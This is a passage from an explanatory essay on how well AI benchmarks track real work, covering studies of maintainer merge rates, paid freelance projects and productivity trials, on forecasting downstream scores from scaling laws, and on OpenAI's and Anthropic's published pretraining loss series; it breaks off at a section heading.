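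Automatic grading further narrows the range of tasks in benchmarks. A program can check that a function returns the right answer, but it can't easily assess whether the documentation is clear.

Benchmarks also remove the advantage of experience. Like the models, the people METR timed for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) were new to each task. Finally, few benchmarks involve other people, such as a colleague who disagrees or a client who changes their mind.

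### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) isolated the effect of grading by judging the same work in two ways. It used 18 requests for fixes and features from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the requests without seeing the tests the human authors had written, and its code passed every test in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

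METR's staff then graded 15 submissions on whether the project could use them as they stood. They looked for problems with the core function, the tests the model wrote, the documentation, the formatting and the general quality of the code. None was ready to merge, and each had problems in at least three of these five areas.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as its time horizon would suggest, so unusually hard tasks don't explain the result. Its time horizon was about an hour, and with a typical slope METR's curve predicts about 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% the model achieved. The models' performance looked worse than expected only when people read the code.

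A patch that fails a holistic review can still be useful. Four of the 15 submissions had passed the human authors' tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these ready, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. METR's staff made these estimates without asking the maintainers, however. Both projects also have higher standards than much commercial software.

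In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study in which maintainers made the decisions. Four of them, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

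On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

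Some patches failed only on style or the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite error, in which tests reject working code. METR looked for this error in a sample of patches that had failed the tests, and maintainers found valid solutions for only one of 27 tasks.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the failures. The study shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided, at least for models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest one METR included.

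### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment and colleagues) includes tasks that no program could grade. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, according to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Being useful to METR's staff was presumably a stricter standard than clearing the bar. Verbal grades like these show the direction of change but not its speed, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

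Length alone doesn't explain why such work is hard for models. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. In this benchmark, which METR developed with Epoch AI, the agent has to re-create a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The task is long, but the goal is clear, because the copy should do whatever the original does. METR found the same generation of agents significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

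Open-ended tasks still play a small part in formal assessments. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September, it used one open-ended research task and a benchmark of conceptual argument. But it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark made mostly of work that clients had already paid for. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers in fields such as product design, architecture, video production and data analysis. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because a few projects were very large.

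A model gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

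In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or nearly a hundred projects, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so one model's lead accounts for about half of the record score. Even 21% would have been a large rise in a year.

This is the best evidence that models' progress extends beyond automatically graded tasks, but the index removes only some of the differences between tests and jobs. The projects are ones that real clients wanted, and people judge the results, but the model still gets a complete brief and doesn't have to deal with anyone. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed human interaction, physical work, or time for results to appear. They also excluded some work that their evaluation website couldn't display,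 such as back-end software. The final projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace they used.

The automation rate also counts a $50 project and a $10,000 project equally, so 41.3% of projects could be a much smaller share of the money. The reliability of the grading needs to be checked again too. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time in 2025, but models failed almost every project then, and two evaluators who rejected every project would have agreed 100% of the time. Close decisions, where evaluators are more likely to disagree, are more common at an automation rate of 41%.

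### Trials with human workers

Productivity trials avoid the problem of matching tasks to jobs by measuring how quickly people get their own work done. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* cites METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. Many of those tasks took people about an hour, roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. METR took the 18 requests in its grading study from the same trial, and it thinks the extra work needed to make AI-written code acceptable helps explain the slowdown.

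The result is now old, and METR has had trouble updating it. METR (2026) reported in February that developers were making choices about their work based on which tasks they expected AI to speed up. If they keep those tasks out of a trial, or refuse to do them without AI, the trial will miss the cases where AI helps most. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measures their productivity.

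METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

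Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it can't show whether the 19% slowdown has become a gain. It shows that a newer model made people faster than an older one did on a task whose result a computer can time. This is useful evidence that better models help the people who use them, but it comes from one task of the kind that benchmarks already favour.

### A lag or a barrier

AI performance on real work may lag behind benchmark scores but improve at a similar pace, in which case forecasters can still use benchmark trends to predict it, with a delay. Alternatively, the gap may exist because current training methods are poorly suited to some kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so models might keep improving at coding and mathematics while making much slower progress on choosing research questions or satisfying colleagues. The delay would then grow,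 and benchmark trends would predict real work less and less accurately.

METR's merge study is a weak test of whether there is a barrier or only a lag. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores (standard error 5.5), which seems to favour a barrier. But when METR included only the models that were the best at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). A pure lag could also make merge rates rise more slowly, because a merge rate still near the bottom of its S-shaped curve would gain fewer points a year even if it were following the same path as benchmark scores, only later.

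OpenAI has better data on recent models. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from OpenAI's own researchers without human intervention. The success rates in the table come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The horizons are rough estimates calculated from those rates using METR's curve, assuming the tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

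| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, these figures suggest that AI performance on real research tasks lags behind performance on METR's suite. The horizon on the research tasks doubled in about five months, not much slower than on the suite. METR measured a horizon of about two hours for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so performance on real research tasks would be around a year and a half behind.

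At 80% success, the horizon hardly grew, so the same figures look like a barrier, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI's internal data imply for the same models, and 41 times as long as the ones Google's internal data imply. He argues that this gap is widening. His benchmark horizons are themselves estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that conversion is risky for tasks this long.

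An 80% standard may also be too strict. Some of the tasks researchers delegate could be impossible or badly described, which would limit the success rate at every task length. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had already accepted, so by that measure even the original programmers would have no 80% horizon. Without a human success rate on OpenAI's tasks, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

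Both trends are uncertain because researchers may have changed what they delegate. They may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate, or handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would lower it. The success rate also depends on whether tasks that needed human help count as successes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

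The pattern of failures doesn't fit the barrier reading neatly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Engineers can test this code for speed and correct output, so a lack of checkable answers probably isn't the main difficulty. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, but also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

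Results from the Remote Labor Index suggest a lag between test scores and real work, at least for work with a clear brief. The top score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly a year. At METR's average slope of 0.6, that is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of task length, compared with about three on METR's own suite. The true slope is unknown, and a model that learned to handle one more type of file could suddenly complete many projects, so this is only a sign that holistic scores can rise as fast as automatic ones.

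AI progress on work without a clear brief depends heavily on whether language models can grade that work well enough to train other models, a possibility METR raised in 2025. If models can do this, developers can reward good judgment much as they now reward correct code, and the barrier should weaken. But models did poorly at scoring philosophical arguments in November, which suggests that they weren't yet reliable judges of at least one such subject.

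## Predicting the scores of a much larger training run

Before starting an expensive training run, developers usually train a series of much smaller models and extrapolate from the results to forecast how the large model will score on tests. Their safety teams also want to know how large a model has to be before it gains a dangerous ability. These forecasts are based on training compute, not dates, so they can be right even if the developer trains the model a year late.

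Researchers can predict a large model's pretraining loss very well. Scores on downstream tasks, such as mathematics problems, are much harder to predict, and most of the research is about how to predict them from the loss.

### How loss falls with compute

To calculate the loss, a tester runs the model on held-out text, records the probability it gave to each token that came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here it is 10, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

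A scaling law is a formula that relates a result of training to the size of the training run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, use this common form for the loss L at training compute C:

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, the reducible loss, follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same fraction. Suppose E is 1.7, η is 0.05, and the reducible loss is 1.0 at 10^20 FLOP (these figures are invented). The reducible loss is then 0.89 at 10^21 FLOP and 0.71 at 10^23, so the total loss falls from 2.7 to 2.41. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss forms a straight line that a forecaster can extend.

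Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Gadre and colleagues got close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use many more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues found that this "over-training" changes λ but barely changes η, so the lines for different token-to-parameter ratios are nearly parallel. They used five small training runs to predict the loss of two runs that needed about 300 times as much compute, with an error of 0.7%.

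Marin, an open research project, has done even better with a forecast it registered in advance. According to its model description *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin predicted the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. Because Marin registered the forecast first, the researchers could not have adjusted the formula after seeing the result.

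These successes depend on careful experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that laws built from small models are unreliable. Differences between small-scale experiments explain some of the disagreement between the best-known early studies.

### From loss to a test score

In the two-step method, the forecaster first fits the loss to compute, then fits the task score to the loss, using the same small models for both. To make a prediction, they put the large model's compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. For the second step, Gadre and colleagues use an exponential curve:

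error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The error rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong, and ε is the rate for a model with a very high loss. The values of k and γ determine how much the error rate falls as the loss falls.

Gadre and colleagues tested the method on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using small runs that together needed a twentieth of its compute. They predicted its average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. They repeated the test with two other sets of training data, and the predicted average was always within 3% of the true value.

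Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26%, 80% or 82% of its true value, depending on the training data. If the true error rate were 30%, a prediction that was off by 80% would miss by 24 percentage points. Nearly all of this inaccuracy must come from the second step, because the loss forecasts were so accurate.

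The accurate prediction of the average is also fragile. When the researchers left the largest of the small models out of the second fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with only 154 million parameters already beat random guessing by ten points.

An earlier back-test gives a better idea of typical accuracy. In a back-test, the forecaster hides the results of the largest models, predicts them from the rest, and compares the predictions with the actual results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 models that covered 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

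Predictions of total scores over a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with larger increases. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few, particularly on multiple-choice tasks, had very large ones. Epoch AI also found that a forecaster needs to see some progress first, because a steep rise is hard to predict from models that can hardly do the task.

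Other researchers replace the general loss with one specific to the task, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Meta did this to forecast scores for Llama 3, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The model-ladder method also uses a task-specific loss, with a "ladder" of small models of increasing size. Researchers have used it to predict the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the ladder works well when a model chooses from a list of answers. The right loss is less clear for a programming task, where many different programs would be correct.

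### Why scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

As accuracy on each step rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole task rises from 1% to 36%. A forecaster who had seen only the first two task scores might expect the next improvement to add another three points, but the next two improvements add eight and then 24. Knowing the accuracy on each step would have let the forecaster predict all of these scores.

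This example is at the centre of a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which models below a certain size score close to chance and show no trend, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Small models then give no warning that a larger one will succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps come from the way testers score the tasks. Gadre and colleagues give their formula for a model that has to reproduce a sequence of ℓ tokens exactly:

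error rate ≈ 1 − (perplexity)^(−ℓ)

This works like the 20-step example, with tokens as the steps. The inverse of the perplexity is the typical probability of a correct token, and an exact match requires every token to be correct, so a smooth fall in the loss can produce a sharp rise in exact matches. The jump largely disappears when the score gives credit for each correct token.

The jump in the task score is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, since a program with one wrong line out of 20 may not run at all. Schaeffer and colleagues address whether the jump is predictable, and they show that a sudden rise in a score doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. But their explanation doesn't cover every case, since Lourie and colleagues point to later research in which some abilities still appeared suddenly after the researchers changed the scoring. Real tasks also differ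 from the example in that one step can be far harder than the others, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

Taking logarithms straightens the curve in the 20-step example, because the logarithm of p^20 is 20 times the logarithm of p. OpenAI used a logarithmic measure in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with a thousand times less compute. The average followed a smooth trend, though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

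A tester can use this method only if weak models succeed at least occasionally in testing. At 0.70 accuracy per step, a model would complete the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, so measuring its success rate would take many thousands of attempts.

Another reason multiple-choice scores are difficult to predict is that they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model answers a question correctly because it gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no wrong answer more than 25%. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one of the wrong answers 45%, so it gets the question wrong. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but also a lower score. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong answers, which an ordinary scaling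 law for the loss doesn't cover. This may be part of the reason multiple-choice tasks did badly in Epoch AI's back-test.

### Predicting the score directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, mostly at Apple, presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They argue that forecasters should leave out the loss and relate the score directly to compute. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they propose:

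−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the model's accuracy, and A and α differ by benchmark. Scores on multiple-choice tests are rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%. Suppose a model has a rescaled accuracy of 50% and α is 0.2. The negative logarithm of 0.5 is 0.69. Ten times the compute reduces that to 0.44, which corresponds to an accuracy of 65%, and another factor of ten gives 76%. The formula can produce the S-shaped curve often seen in benchmark scores with only two fitted numbers.

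The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. A more flexible formula that lets the trend change direction had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points.

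They also tested two versions of the two-step method, which were off by an average of 4.4 and 4.7 points across the benchmarks, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the difference to accumulated errors, since any error in the predicted loss carries over into the second formula, which adds its own. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, one two-step version fitted the small models better than the flexible direct formula but predicted the large ones less accurately. A close fit to the small models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

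This is good evidence for the direct method over short jumps, but Krajewski and colleagues designed the experiment around that method. They left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because these disturbed the fit. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above an amount of compute that varied by task. The formula assumes accuracy will eventually reach 100%, which is impossible on a benchmark with faulty questions, so they offer a version with a lower ceiling for such benchmarks.

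How well scores can be predicted also depends on the training data. When researchers trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, scores on general knowledge still rose predictably, but scores in mathematics and programming stayed at chance. A formula fitted to those models would have been useless for predicting the scores of a larger run with more code in its training data.

Krajewski and colleagues extended the direct method to repeated attempts, so the forecast also depends on the inference budget. They predicted how often a model would solve a HumanEval problem at least once in k attempts. In their data, a larger k helped more when the model had more training compute, so they included an interaction term. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 points on runs with more compute or more attempts than those they had fitted.

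### Using models that already exist

All these methods require training a series of models in the same way, which few outsiders can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses about 100 publicly available models. It reduces their scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying capability measures, much as Epoch AI later did with its single index.

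Within a family of models from one developer, these measures rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The same measures also predict performance on more complicated tasks across families. A forecaster can therefore use all the public models to learn how the measures relate to scores on a difficult task, then use one family's line to estimate how much compute that family would need to reach a given score.

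Observational laws cover a wider range of models than a laboratory could train for an experiment, but the models differ in more than compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining compute can score very differently because of post-training. It estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of compute, instead of the average. It also cites evidence that scores look more predictable after models are trained on the test tasks, though this training makes models from different periods harder to compare.

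Marin combines observational laws with the two-step method. Its small models score near chance on the benchmarks, so Marin can't use them to learn how loss relates to accuracy. Instead, it uses the small models to forecast a task-specific loss, then converts that loss to a score with a curve fitted to other developers' models. This assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy for Marin's models as for the others.

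Researchers can also let software learn the shape of the curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the training histories of public models. It predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a logistic curve. Because the network doesn't assume a particular formula, it can predict scores that level off or fall. But it is harder to check than a formula, because it doesn't reduce the relationship to a few fitted numbers that people can inspect.

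### When the small models score near zero

Forecasts are most valuable for tasks that no small model can do, but the usual methods have nothing to extrapolate for those tasks. Two studies from 2026 get more information out of weak models by giving them part or all of a correct solution.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run a model over an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the key steps a high probability when it reaches them. The researchers calculate ten statistics, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, and weight the tokens in eight ways, which gives 80 possible measures. Some of these record how strongly the model favors a wrong token, which the loss on the correct token doesn't show.

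They tested the measures on copies of OLMo-3-7B that its developer saved throughout training and released. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted the relationship between a measure and accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps, then used it to predict the finished model's accuracy at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error was about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they used the general loss and 5.5 with compute. But the new measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks.

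The 18-fold jump is within a single training run, so it doesn't show that the method can predict a larger model's scores. Patel and colleagues leave that question open. They have also tried this kind of forecast only on fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the benchmark itself easier. They might show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. A third method mixes in the predictions of a stronger "teacher" model. The hint level H is zero on the original benchmark and rises as the model gets more help. The researchers test every small model at many hint levels and fit one formula to all the results:

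accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × logistic(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute. A and B are the top and bottom of the S-shaped curve, and F is a minimum score for models that can barely do the task. Inside the logistic function, a hint can substitute for compute. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 3, for example, raising H by one would help as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. The score of a small model with a large hint therefore helps predict the score of a large model with no hint. To make the forecast, the researchers set H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

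Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, Marin's series of models. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solve at most 2% of GSM8K problems, while the 10^23 FLOP model solves 25.9%. Using the teacher method and only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the large model's compute, they predicted its score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

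They also tested other families of models on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across these and Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method can fail badly with so little information. It used the two smallest models in one family to predict that the largest would score nearly 100%, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was 3 points off.

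This is the most promising answer so far to the problem of near-zero scores, but it was back-tested on a large Delphi model that already existed. Its accuracy also depended on repeated training runs. The average error across different sets of small models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when each compute level had one run instead of up to three. Delphi was the only series in the study that its developer had designed for scaling experiments.

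The method also needs a correct, readable solution to each problem, which may not exist for tasks that nobody has solved yet. The researchers suggest that replaying part of a successful attempt could serve as a hint for an agent, which would then finish the task, but they haven't tested this.

### How often scaling laws for tasks fail

Gadre and colleagues had selected 17 tasks from a set of 46. Lourie and colleagues checked all 46 to see whether the score on each follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss improved, or changed direction.

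The 61% figure isn't a failure rate for useful forecasts. Many of the tasks were too hard for such small models, so a lack of trend may only mean that the models hadn't reached the point where scores begin to rise. Lourie and colleagues also count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, though a forecaster could sometimes predict one with a different curve. Krajewski and colleagues got much better results by using popular benchmarks and leaving out scores near chance. The two studies agree that forecasters can't assume a task will be predictable before they see some progress on it.

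More troubling, apparently harmless choices can change the trend. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training data on CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation. One set looked better when they measured loss on web pages and the other when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases.

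Trends also differed between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on ten shared tasks and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, where the groups had used different numbers of answer choices, scores changed direction as the loss fell in one group's data but followed a clean trend in the other's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster would need to check the trend using the same training data and version of the test as the planned run.

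Loss predicts benchmark scores even less well when models come from different developers. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models by loss on web text and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on six reasoning benchmarks. The correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A scaling law fitted to one developer's models is therefore of little use for predicting how a competitor's model with the same loss would score.

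### Comparing the jumps with a new generation of models

The table shows the size of the jumps in these tests. Some studies measure the jump from all the small runs combined and others from the largest small run, so small differences between the jumps don't matter.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Jump in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | pretraining loss | 300 times | 0.2% of the loss |
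| Epoch AI | total scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU | 10 times | 6 points on average |
| Gadre and colleagues | average of 17 tasks | 20 times | under 1 point |
| Krajewski and colleagues | twelve separate benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues | ten separate benchmarks, later in the same run | 18 times | 2.4 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K, with hints | 1,000 times | under 3 points |

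Public information about how much training compute grows between frontier generations is poor. A LessWrong post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, guesses that the largest models will go from about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, about 15 times as much. The 2026 figure may be far too high for at least one developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

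If the next jump is about 15-fold, it is within the range several of these studies covered. A developer forecasting its own model would probably face a larger jump, because it would want to use runs much cheaper than its last frontier model. For a thousandfold jump, the only precedents for predicting scores are OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and the hinted laws, and both rest on a narrow set of programming or mathematics problems.

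The largest Delphi model also used only a thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Frontier models saturated most of the tested benchmarks long ago, and none of the benchmarks required a model to work as an agent for hours. An error of two points on a science quiz is weak evidence of the likely error on METR's long software tasks, where a model has to get many more steps right.

Developers also change their data and methods between generations, whereas most of these experiments kept them fixed. A developer that finds a better training method has to train a new series of small models before it can rely on the old curve. Finally, most of these tests predicted the scores of models before post-training, so they left out gains that users of a frontier model get.

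## What compute and pretraining loss leave out

Outsiders often have only a rough estimate of the training compute behind a frontier model. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which is more informative than a compute estimate. Anthropic released the losses of its own models in December. Outsiders can now check how closely AI progress has followed improvements in pretraining.

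### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured each model before post-training, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it fell below 0.8 in 2026. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 45% for a model with a loss of 0.8.

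*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the analyst fits the trend. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

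The loss fell unevenly in the earlier period, which the line doesn't show. At the line's rate of 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 in just over three years, but it fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. It then hardly moved for almost three years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was close to GPT-4. The series therefore looks more like a fall, a long plateau and another fall than a slow trend that suddenly sped up.

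### Doubts about the break

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may be one source of distortion. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the total is still 910, but the loss per token rises to 1.01. The switch could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did, the new tokenizer caused part of the plateau, and the later acceleration was smaller than it looks. Dividing the total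 loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

The tokenizer is a less likely explanation for the fall during 2026. In an experiment the programmer Willison describes on his blog, the reported token count for the same input was identical across seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, which suggests that they share a tokenizer.

The choice of text could matter more. Lourie and colleagues found that the text used to measure loss can change which of two sets of training data looks better. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on a set of code would fall faster than the loss on other writing. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

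Even if the break is real, it may be specific to OpenAI. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and used the computing capacity it had added in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

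Anthropic's curve gives gw's account some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR says this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. If OpenAI was catching up, its long-run average is a better guide than its 2026 rate. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.8 over about four years, which is roughly 0.05 a year, a third of the recent pace.

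### Models with the same loss

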